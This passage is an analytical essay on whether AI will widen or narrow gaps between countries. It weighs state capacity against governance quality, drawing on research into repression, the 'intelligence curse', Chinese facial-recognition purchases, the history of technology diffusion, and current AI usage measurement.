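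This argument is strong for skills that a government could rent. But an auditor also needs records of what people earn, a legal right to demand more information, courts that enforce the tax bill and a minister who doesn't call off the audit of a friend's company. AI auditors would make a good treasury cheaper to build, but the rulers Besley and Persson describe still wouldn't want one, because they expect their rivals to take control of it. If administrative skill becomes cheap everywhere, differences in governance quality could account for more of the remaining gap between countries.

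A government's existing systems would also affect how soon it could use AI officials. Hammond describes how staff in different parts of the US health department could not share files because their systems were incompatible. AI agents would have the same trouble until someone made the systems compatible. A country with connected records could start years earlier, though this advantage might disappear once other countries caught up.

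Dickens considers it possible that AI systems will end up making the decisions themselves. That would erase today's differences most completely, because honest ministers and good records would then be of little use to any country.

### Too slow to build

Someone can believe that better institutions would help and still doubt that trying to build them is worthwhile. Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) discusses how to deploy advanced AI without causing a catastrophe or letting someone less cautious get there first. A reader asked whether new institutions, such as prediction markets and improved voting systems, might help society make better decisions about this, but worried that they could take decades to mature.

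Karnofsky replied that improving institutions was a good goal but not his focus. He agreed that the timing was a big problem. He also thought it very hard to find reforms that would improve decisions in general, because the long-run effects of reforms such as a new voting system are difficult to predict as circumstances change. He preferred to work out which specific measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help governments judge and adopt them.

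The timing problem is less serious if AI might take longer than expected. In a comment collected in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky argued that even a 10–25% chance of a later transition gave a foundation some reason not to spend all its money early. The same reasoning gives some support to slow reforms.

His worry about predictability is harder to answer. Prediction markets and new voting systems are unusually speculative, and recruiting tax inspectors by examination seems much safer. But researchers disagree about how much even that reform achieves, as the dispute over merit-based bureaucracy and growth shows.

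Karnofsky's objection applies to building new capacity, and a country that already has good institutions does not need to wait for them. If reform is as slow as he fears, weak states will not catch up before the transition, and countries will enter it with state capacity about as unequal as it is now.

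## The view that the same capacity can serve repression

If countries enter the transition with about the state capacity they have now, some of the most capable governments will be ones their citizens cannot vote out or take to court. The wage records that let a benefits office pay a dismissed call-centre worker within two weeks would also let a security service identify and pressure a dissident's employer.

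People who worry that state capacity can serve repression mostly accept that it helps a government carry out its decisions. But they argue that it helps with bad decisions too, so the effect of AI on a country depends on governance quality, and above all on whether rulers have to answer to their people.

### The narrow corridor

Much of this thinking starts from *The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society, whose members can organise, protest and remove their rulers. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they call a state that is too weak to keep order or protect rights an absent Leviathan, and one that dominates its society a despotic Leviathan. On a graph of society's power against the state's power, free countries sit in a narrow diagonal band between these two kinds of state. A measure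 of state capacity gives a country's position on only one axis, so a free country and a despotic one can have the same score.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They think the corridor is narrow partly because technology keeps shifting the balance. For example, factories brought large numbers of workers together, making mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining.

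AGI could shift power toward the state or away from it. A government could use AI to watch every camera feed live, instead of having officers review recordings after a crime. But if AI spreads faster among citizens and companies than among officials, people could use it to create fake identities, organise an insurgency or build financial structures too complex for a tax office to follow.

Bullock and colleagues describe three ways state capacity could serve repression. One is through officials' everyday decisions. Officials often overlook minor breaches of the law. In 2022 Tesla had to recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs, although human drivers regularly do this at empty junctions. If AI made everyone's breaches equally visible, a government could punish all of them, or only those of its critics. Human officials also sometimes refuse orders out of loyalty to the public,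 and nobody knows whether AI agents would reliably do the same.

AI could also make repression easier by changing the structure of government. Today a minister's order usually passes through many people before it affects a citizen, and any of them can object, delay it or leak it. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to move agencies towards "system-level bureaucracy", in which software makes decisions centrally and few officials deal with individual cases. Control would then pass to very few people unless governments deliberately arrange for wider input.

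AI could also change how citizens tell the government what they want. Researchers are testing whether language models can predict people's views on policy. A future model that predicted someone's views accurately might represent that person on hundreds of questions a year, which could make government more responsive. But whoever controlled the models could distort the views that reached the government.

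The other channels could also work in favour of liberty. America's tax agency audits many low earners because their returns are simple enough for its old software to handle. Better AI could handle the complicated returns of the rich. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate how likely a country is to leave the corridor on either side.

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) is more definite about who is at risk. It argues that AI will help governments with sound institutions collect taxes and detect fraud, but may make governance worse where a small elite already runs the state for its own benefit. Like Nagar and Eaves, it predicts that countries will diverge, but it treats governance quality as more important than capacity in determining which way a country goes.

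### Rulers who no longer need their people

Rulers have often treated people better because they needed them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) points out that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to prevent strikes and riots, which threatened their safety and their factories. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food. Carvalho describes a future in which AI and robots end this dependence, and elites dismantle public schools, healthcare and pensions because they no longer gain from them. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case and argues for it without a mathematical model.

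Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, set out the incentives step by step. They compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need a productive population, so it has less reason to educate one. With AI, they expect the following:

1. AI does most work more cheaply than people can, so firms stop hiring and then dismiss staff, starting with the most junior.
2. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, rather than on taxes from workers.
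3. Schools, healthcare and fair courts no longer pay for themselves by making people more productive, so rulers have less reason to fund them.
4. People cannot force rulers to fund them, because strikes no longer hurt, machines can replace soldiers, and surveillance catches organisers early.

Either automation or cheap surveillance can be enough to make a ruler drop public services, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the services cost the ruler 100 a year, bring in 70 in extra tax, and prevent unrest that would cost the ruler another 50. They are worth 120 to the ruler, who keeps them. If automation cuts the extra tax to 20, the services are worth only 70 and the ruler drops them. Now suppose there is no automation, but the ruler can prevent the same unrest by spending 10 on surveillance. The services then save the ruler only that 10 instead of 50, so they are worth 80 and the ruler again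 drops them.

Rethink Priorities applies the point about surveillance to governments that offer their people growth in return for obedience. If AI makes it easier to control information and suppress dissent, such a government can survive without delivering growth.

The argument about jobs requires AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work, and Drago and Laine expect capable robots to arrive later than software that does office work. As long as rulers need people for some large category of work, those people keep some bargaining power.

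The argument about revenue is easier to check. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when other governments' revenue looks more like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's.

However, the comparison with oil fits countries that host AI companies much better than it fits others. Governments elsewhere may be unable to tax most of the profit from AI, as Carvalho also expects, which would leave their rulers without a windfall to live on. They might still neglect their people, but for lack of money rather than because they had found a better source of it.

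Rulers of oil states with similar windfalls can also behave very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did during a rebellion in the 1970s.

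A lot therefore depends on whether AI would remove that threat. Weapons have changed the balance between rulers and people before. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate everyone else. Power became less concentrated when iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm large infantry forces. Drago and Laine, who take this example from a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues, fear that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. But rebels can buy cheap drones too, so drones might instead make power less concentrated, as iron did.

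### Institutions that might break the chain

Norway found oil and became one of the richest countries in the world, with a national investment fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit its institutions, because it was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy, sound courts and a critical press. They also cite research suggesting that countries with strong democracies before they found oil avoided the political damage most others suffered.

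Democracy changes the ruler's calculation in the made-up example, because a government that drops popular services may lose the next election whether or not the voters have jobs. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

But Norway is a weaker precedent than it seems. Most of its government's revenue still comes from outside the oil industry, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, so they never lost their economic bargaining power. No democracy has yet been through a period when its government needed hardly any workers. Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to penalise generosity, since a country that taxes its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that doesn't. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary but that institutions alone won't be stable, so they also want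 developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and to make it as widely available as possible.

Other ways of escaping the resource curse look less promising in the case of AI. Saudi Arabia is developing other industries partly because oil will not last forever. AI revenue would not run out in the same way, so a government that relied on it would have less reason to find work for its people. The threat of revolt might not protect people for long either, because a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them once the threat has passed.

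Courts are another safeguard, but they can only stop a government from breaking the law, and old laws may allow much that only AI makes practical. Rethink Priorities notes that the US Department of Defense pressed the AI company Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, which could include mass surveillance of Americans. Where the law leaves such gaps, people's protection depends on the legislature closing them.

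### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Some of the best evidence that AI already helps autocrats comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local governments there buy more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and whether the AI then reduces unrest.

To measure unrest, the researchers used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and identified about 28,000 contracts with police and other security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

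They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, in each quarter of the year:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The controls include local income, population and government revenue. The estimate of β was about 0.20, so when unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so officials seem mostly to have reacted to it rather than anticipated it.

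Something else, such as a local slump, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, thunder or rain in a prefecture affects whether people protest there too, and bad weather is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way. When they used only the unrest that weather could predict, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how their method randomly divides the data. Across 100 divisions, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

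The effect of these purchases is harder to measure, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that tends to bring unrest, and found that it led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already acquired more AI. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no such difference. This makes it less likely that the prefectures with more police AI had less unrest simply because they were becoming richer or more modern.

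Police forces that bought more AI hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is modest evidence for Drago and Laine's claim that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people.

Repression also seems to have helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for ordinary businesses, and the company was about three times as likely to start exporting. An autocrat may therefore be able to maintain control and still encourage innovation.

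Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, before governments could use chatbots to read messages or AI agents to investigate individuals. They compare places within one capable autocracy, so their results show that such a state can use AI for control, but not whether it does so better than a weaker state would.

Weaker states may be able to buy the same tools. Carvalho cites a companion study by the same economists, which found that China exports this technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. Rethink Priorities reports that surveillance AI is reaching governments that lack the resources to build it. If these systems work without a competent administration, repression will depend less on state capacity than this view implies.

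China has used its capacity to restrain companies as well as citizens. In 2025 its government tightened the rules on private facial recognition, reportedly after public complaints, and required organisations that handle the face data of at least 100,000 people to file with regulators. It was also consolidating its own control of the internet, according to Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule*. Chinese citizens may therefore end up better protected against facial recognition in shops than against its use by the police.

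### Weak states are dangerous too

An obvious reply is that a state too weak to regulate industry or run public services can still repress people. Jailing opponents takes much less administrative skill than running a health service. Eibl and Hertog describe Equatorial Guinea's state as barely developed outside the security services, yet the same ruler has held power there since 1979. In Myanmar, unregulated rare earth mining boomed after the 2021 military coup, and Rethink Priorities describes how the money flowed through ethnic militias and helped finance the regime.

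Weak states also struggle to restrain private power, which AI could increase. Carvalho gives the example of a firm that dismisses staff and reorganises its work around AI. The AI supplier can then raise prices and take most of the gain, because the firm can no longer manage without the AI. If a few companies supplied much of a country's mental labour, they could threaten to cut off access, which would affect the whole country much like a national strike.

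Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy that limits how much of the economy anyone controls, rather than only protecting consumers from high prices. This would be hard to enforce because one investor could control an entire group of companies through chains of 51% stakes while being entitled to only about 30% of its profits. A regulator would have to trace those chains, obtain the records and win in court against companies that Carvalho expects to spend heavily on lobbying and legal defence, which few weak states could do.

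Cheap AI would reduce the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong open model in January 2025 made it more plausible that many countries could run advanced AI without depending on an American supplier. Carvalho thinks this would weaken the AI companies' hold over governments, but the owners of other businesses would still need fewer workers. For that reason, Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, to make it harder for a small elite to capture the legislature.

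This reply is partly convincing, because low capacity protects nobody, but more capacity would not necessarily make people freer under an unaccountable government. The effect depends on the kind of capacity. A better police database in an autocracy mostly helps the police, while independent courts, auditors and competition authorities can restrain both officials and companies.

### Where the three views part

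People who expect capable states to do better, people who expect a reset and people who fear repression could probably agree that honest and competent government is a good thing. Much of what divides them is factual, and six questions matter most:

- Did capable states absorb earlier technologies better? If competent government helped countries to benefit from electricity or computers, it is more likely to help them with AI. If rich countries simply adopted everything sooner, the history says little about institutions.
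- Are well-governed countries adopting AI faster today than other countries with similar incomes? A clear lead would support the case for capacity, although people who expect a reset could reply that today's AI is not yet transformative.
- Do capable states regulate AI better and respond better to fast-moving crises? Hammond's argument suggests that established bureaucracies may be too tied to existing rules, while people who fear repression would also ask whether governments give up emergency powers afterwards.
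- Can capable states tax the gains from AI, and do they share them? Drago and Laine expect rulers to lose the incentive to share, unless democratic institutions hold.
- How long does capacity take to build, and can AI supply it? If governments can buy much of it as software, both democracies and autocracies could become more capable very quickly.
- How much of today's advantage would survive the transition? Capacity and accountability might not survive equally well, and a country that kept its police databases but lost its free elections would be in more danger than it is now.

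## Whether capable states absorbed earlier technologies better

A technology can reach a country long before most people there use it. A capital city's first telephone exchange may connect a few ministries and hotels fifty years before the countryside gets lines. Economists therefore measure both the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the intensity of use, which is how much the country then uses it relative to the size of its economy. A capable government might shorten the lag, raise the intensity, or do both or neither.

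### Arrival and use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags. The paper calculates that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

Hardly anyone recorded when the first tractor or electric furnace reached most countries, so researchers have to infer the date from how use grew afterwards. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, did this for 25 technologies in 139 countries. In simplified form, their equation is:

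log(use) = a + b × year + c × log(years since arrival)

The full version also accounts for each country's income and for broad trends in Western and other countries. For a given technology, b and c are the same everywhere, while a and the date of arrival differ between countries. Two years after arrival, one more year increases the time since arrival by 50%, but fifty years after arrival it adds only 2%. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then settles into a steadier path. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived there recently. Once two countries' curves have straightened, the vertical gap between them is the difference in intensity.

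The table gives averages for some of these technologies across all countries with usable estimates. The last column compares intensity with the average for 17 Western countries, including Japan, which Comin and Mestieri count as Western.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
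| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags shrank in both Western and non-Western countries, and they shrank faster outside the West. On the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the others, while one invented in 1983 took about 11 and 14 years. But the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened. On the trend line, non-Western intensity of use fell from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983.

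The second trend is weak. A technology's year of invention accounts for only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the table shows a smaller gap for computers and the internet than for telephones and cars. The gap is wider than it was for the earliest machines, but it has not grown with each new technology. Comin and Mestieri also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise.

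Lower intensity still seems to have greatly reduced relative incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times as high by 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, it reproduced about 75% of this widening. The late arrival of technologies caused about half of the model's divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, arrival times converged, and the gap in intensity drove incomes apart. If that gap had stayed at its pre-industrial size, relative incomes in the model would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

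Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Their measure combines everything that holds back one technology in one country, from missing roads and scarce credit to taxes and hostile interest groups, only some of which are failures of government.

The lag before a new technology reaches a country has almost stopped mattering for AI. The US share of the world's traffic to generative AI tools fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% a month later, according to Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. But use ranges from a clerk asking a chatbot to polish a letter to a hospital reorganising its wards around AI. The argument that capable states will absorb AI better concerns uses like the hospital's, which need reliable power, clean records, trained staff and somebody with the authority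 to change how the wards work. For history to support that argument, better-governed countries must have used earlier technologies more intensively than other countries with similar incomes.

Fink and colleagues are more hopeful about the gap in intensity. They extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies and found that developing countries use a typical one at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies. Mobile networks were the exception, at 110% for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, which they see as a sign that digital technologies let poorer countries catch up. However, their data for these networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, including people who can't afford a smartphone. The figures therefore mostly measure whether a network has arrived, not how much people use it, and they come from only 23 to 43 countries per network.

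### Capable countries or rich ones

*World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, covers ten technologies in 185 countries and measures how many years earlier the United States had used each one as intensively. These lags closely tracked how many years each country was behind the United States in income. That could be because rich countries buy more of everything, because technology makes countries rich, or because good government causes both.

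Comin and Mestieri's method partly addresses the first possibility, since it lets demand for a technology rise with income. The divergence in intensity remained even when they let demand rise faster than income. But their equations included no measure of government, so they could not test the third possibility.

Technology can also increase state capacity, as when railways and the telegraph helped the American federal bureaucracy grow. In 1900, countries with dense railways also tended to have good administration, partly because the railways had helped to produce it.

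The number of technologies in these studies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, the same three economists found that countries rank in very nearly the same order for one technology as for another. If a country led in telephones, it probably led in tractors too. Whatever put Sweden ahead of Peru in one technology probably helped put it ahead in the next, so 25 technologies are closer to one test repeated 25 times than to 25 separate tests.

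Labhard, Lehtimäki and Baccianti (2025), in *Digitalisation, institutions and governance, and diffusion*, tested the effect of government more directly. They followed internet use and broadband subscriptions in 100 countries from the late 1990s to 2020, with a model that economists borrowed from the study of epidemics:

change in adoption = speed × (ceiling − current adoption)

People pick up a technology from others who have it, so adoption starts slowly, accelerates, and levels off near a ceiling. Better government might speed up adoption, raise the ceiling, or both. Labhard and colleagues compared each country with itself in other years, holding income and education constant.

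They built two scores from the World Bank's governance indicators. Their "institutions" score averages government effectiveness, political stability, and voice and accountability. Their "governance" score averages regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. The first mixes state capacity with accountability and the second mostly covers governance quality, so neither isolates state capacity.

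Across the 100 countries, a higher institutions score was linked to wider internet use in all the main versions of the test, most strongly where few people were online yet. The link to broadband adoption was weak or absent. A higher governance score was sometimes linked to slower adoption, especially of broadband. Within the European Union, neither score was consistently linked to adoption. Labhard and colleagues suggest that complicated regulation may slow the spread of more advanced technologies.

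The mixed results may be due to measurement error in the World Bank's scores. Even over two decades, the scores seldom change by more than their margin of error, and a method that compares each country with itself relies on these small changes. Such noise tends to hide real effects and can flip the sign of an estimate from one version to the next. The finding on internet use is therefore stronger evidence than the failure to find much for broadband. However, it covers only how many people were online, not how much they used the internet or what for.

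*Forging Strength* (Imam and Jalles, 2025) studies growth instead of technology, but it comes closest to separating state capacity from governance quality. Imam and Jalles measured capacity with Hanson and Sigman's index, and institutional quality with ratings of government effectiveness and of political and civil liberties. They identified sudden improvements in these measures in up to 130 countries between 1970 and 2022, such as the largest tenth of annual gains in a country's own history, and tracked income per person over the following years.

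Imam and Jalles found that improvements in institutions led to the largest gains. Improvements in capacity had weaker effects on average but were highly effective when institutions also improved. This fits the idea that a stronger tax office does more good when rulers face some limits on how they use the money. The division between institutions and capacity is debatable, however, because Imam and Jalles count government effectiveness under institutions, and it is close to what most researchers mean by state capacity. They may therefore be crediting institutions with some of what capacity achieved.

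They also tried to rule out the possibility that growth was improving government. For capacity, they used deadly natural disasters, on the theory that these push governments to build up the state, and the results were similar. But a deadly earthquake also affects growth by destroying roads and factories and starting a rebuilding boom, so this method can't isolate the effect of capacity.

### Who blocks a new technology

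A new technology sometimes spreads slowly because the owners of an older one lobby against it. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) test for this with data on 20 technologies in 23 countries. They compare new technologies that compete with an old one, as railways did with canals, to those that have no close rival. Poverty or bad schools should slow down both kinds. If weak courts and unaccountable politicians mainly slow down the technologies that have a rival, lobbying is a likely reason.

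The study found that new technologies with a rival spread more slowly, relative to those without one, in countries where legislators had a freer hand, courts were ineffective, the government was undemocratic or the military was in charge. Because it compares technologies within the same country, the study accounts for income differences between countries better than most. Its main limitation is that all 23 countries were leading industrial economies.

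An earlier version of the paper, by Comin and Hobijn (2006), has a model of when lobbying works. The makers of the old technology pay legislators to regulate the new one, which raises its cost. The new technology wins anyway if:

d × (a / (a + τ))^α ≥ 1

Here d is how much more output the new technology gives from the same inputs, a is the cost of a unit of either technology, τ is the cost that regulation adds to the new one, and α is how strongly output responds to extra inputs. If α is 0.5, a regulation that adds 44% to the cost can stop a new technology that is 10% better, but not one that is more than 20% better.

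On this model, AI should spread easily wherever it is far better than what it replaces. Lobbying would matter more for a tool that drafts contracts slightly more cheaply than a junior lawyer, in a country where lawyers are well organised. Governance quality protects such a tool through courts that strike down improper rules and legislators who can lose their seats. State capacity alone could slow adoption, since a government that enforces its laws well will also enforce a ban that the lawyers lobbied for.

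Rulers may block a technology because it threatens their hold on power. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) argues that a ruler weighs the extra wealth a new technology would bring against the risk that it would cost them power. Railways, for example, raise tax revenue, but they also help people and ideas travel and create rich merchants who don't depend on the ruler. In the following made-up example, holding power is worth 100 to a ruler without railways and 130 with them.

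| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without railways | Chance with railways | Expected value without | Expected value with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 99% | 97% | 99 | 126 | Adopt |
| In close competition with rivals | 40% | 50% | 40 | 65 | Adopt |
| In power but threatened | 90% | 60% | 90 | 78 | Block |
| Threatened at home and from abroad | 55% | 60% | 55 | 78 | Adopt |

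A secure ruler has nothing to fear from railways. A ruler with strong rivals will probably lose power if the country stagnates, so blocking railways is no safer than allowing them. The rulers who block railways are between these two extremes. They are comfortable for now but depend on an existing order that railways would disturb. A foreign enemy can change their minds, because a country without railways may lose the next war.

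Acemoglu and Robinson apply this mostly to Europe and America. Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century, while the aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back. Japan and China make a clearer comparison, because Western navies put pressure on both at about the same time.

American warships arrived in Japan in 1853 and forced the shogun's government to open its ports. In 1868 a group led mainly by samurai from outlying domains overthrew that government in the Meiji Restoration. The new rulers had argued that the old regime could not defend the country, and their position depended little on its way of governing. By 1871 they had abolished the domains, and in 1872 they opened a railway between Tokyo and Yokohama, built with British engineers and a British loan. For them, as in the last row of the table, refusing new technology was more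 dangerous than adopting it.

China's Qing dynasty faced a foreign threat too, having lost two wars to Western powers by 1860. But it had also barely survived the Taiping Rebellion, which killed tens of millions of people between 1850 and 1864. Its Manchu rulers were a small minority in China and governed through officials who owed their rank to examinations in the Confucian classics. In 1876 a British company opened a short railway from Shanghai to Wusong without permission. The government bought it and tore it up the following year. By the mid-1890s Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of track and China had a few hundred.

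While the Qing dynasty resisted railways, it bought steamships and built modern arsenals, which strengthened its own forces. Its fear of railways turned out to be reasonable. China began building them in earnest after losing a war to Japan in 1895, and protests over who should own the lines helped set off the 1911 revolution that ended the dynasty.

This comparison fits the model well, but other explanations fit it too. Comin and Hobijn use the same Chinese railways as a case study of lobbying by people with an interest in older transport. Another possible explanation is that Japan had the more capable state. In *Asia's Little Divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi (2014) found that before 1850 Japan's rulers already collected more tax per person than China's and provided more local public goods. Because the two countries differed in size, capacity and the security of their rulers, this comparison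 can't show how much each difference mattered. Japan also wasn't always quick to adopt new technology. In their other case study, Comin and Hobijn say that lobbying held back the telephone under Japan's military regime between 1932 and 1945.

Political will did not bring quick prosperity either. Japan's income per person was 42% of the average for today's OECD countries in 1870 and only 56% in 1920. The Meiji government imported a railway within four years of taking power, but training the engineers, managers and mechanics needed to make the whole economy productive took generations.

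### Skills and the rise of great powers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding considers those engineers and mechanics central to why great powers rise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, than on inventing a new industry, dominating it and earning the profits, which is the explanation in many other accounts. General-purpose technologies can improve almost every industry, but spreading them takes decades because each industry has to work out how to use them. It also takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, who need training, common technical standards and contact between universities and firms. Ding calls these arrangements skill infrastructure.

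In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, helped by a broad system for training mechanical engineers. A century later, Japanese companies sold about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. The United States stayed ahead. Ding argues that this was because it had trained far more people in computer science and used computers in more of its economy.

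This history supports part of the case for capable states. It suggests that a country can benefit from AI without building the best models, and that public institutions can make a large difference to how well it uses them. But the institutions that mattered here were colleges, professional societies and standards bodies. In the 1870s American political parties still handed out federal jobs as rewards, while Germany had a much more professional civil service, so anyone using an index of bureaucratic quality from that decade to predict which country would do better would have wrongly chosen Germany.

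The American government did help technology spread, though. In 1862 Congress gave the states federal land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and engineering. Granting the land took little administrative skill, and the colleges brought benefits for a century. A government may be able to speed diffusion a lot with a few good decisions, even if most of its agencies are mediocre.

Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions, and the countries in them were already among the world's richest and strongest. The United States also had a huge internal market and plenty of coal, iron and oil. A theory that explains why it overtook Britain may be of limited use to a small, poor country deciding whether to reform its civil service or its technical colleges first.

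### Technologies that spread without a strong state

In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message. Customers hand cash to a local shopkeeper, who credits their phone, and the recipient can collect the cash from another shop. Kenya's government scored well below the world average for effectiveness at the time, and most Kenyans had no bank account. Within about seven years, nearly every household had at least one M-Pesa user.

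M-Pesa succeeded in Kenya partly because it didn't depend on institutions that worked badly there. Customers paid in before they spent, so it needed no bank branches, courts or credit records. One competent regulator, the central bank, was enough to stop the banks from blocking the service. It let Safaricom start without a banking licence, and when the banks complained and the finance ministry ordered an audit in 2008, the audit cleared M-Pesa to continue.

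*The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) estimated that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty, about 2% of the country's total. But any effect on economy-wide productivity is hard to see. Kenya's economy grew no faster in the decade after the launch than in the three years before it. Political violence and drought in 2008 make that comparison rough, but a technology that had transformed production should have had a clearer effect on growth. M-Pesa made it cheaper to move money, but Kenya's farms, factories and power supply changed little.

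AI on a phone could follow the same pattern. Millions of people might get useful advice about their health, crops or legal rights without government help, while the economy still grows at its old pace. That would be good for many of them, but it would leave the gap between their country and better-run ones about as wide as before.

Dani Rodrik's *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013) is a bigger challenge to the view that institutions decide which countries catch up. It compares output per worker in the same industries across 118 countries. The further an industry was behind the world's leaders, the faster its productivity grew, and this held without adjusting for the quality of a country's policies or institutions. The gap closed by about 2.9% a year. At that rate, an industry with a tenth of the leader's productivity would reach about a third of it after 24 years.

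Rodrik's data cover only formal firms, which in poor countries are usually the larger and better-run ones. *New Evidence on Sectoral Labor Productivity* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2022) included informal workers in 64 mostly poor countries and found no tendency for manufacturing as a whole to catch up. Both results can be true if formal factories improve quickly while small workshops do not improve.

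Rodrik also explains that whole economies failed to converge, even though their factories did, because too few people in poor countries worked in those factories and the share grew slowly. Institutions may have had most of their influence on how fast that share grew. A factory that sells abroad can buy a generator, hire foreign engineers and settle disputes in a London court, but a tailor who wants to register a business, borrow money and take on ten workers depends on the local power company, bank and judge.

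AI could divide economies in the same way. A bank or an outsourcing company in a badly governed country might use AI nearly as well as its competitors elsewhere, because it can pay for what the state fails to provide. Small shops, public clinics and rural schools can't afford to do that, and in many poor countries most people work in such places or rely on them for help.

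## Whether well-governed countries are adopting AI faster today

AI companies can see roughly where their users are, so researchers can track the spread of AI almost as it happens. The data only partly support the idea that well-governed countries adopt AI faster. Rich countries use AI more, and firms in well-governed countries seem to use it more deeply. But income explains much of the difference, and some countries with excellent governments use AI less than poorer or worse-governed ones.

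### What the usage figures count

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which adjusts anonymised data from Microsoft's software for access to devices and for use on phones. The measure covers 147 economies and correlates strongly with GDP. It is less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). It also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

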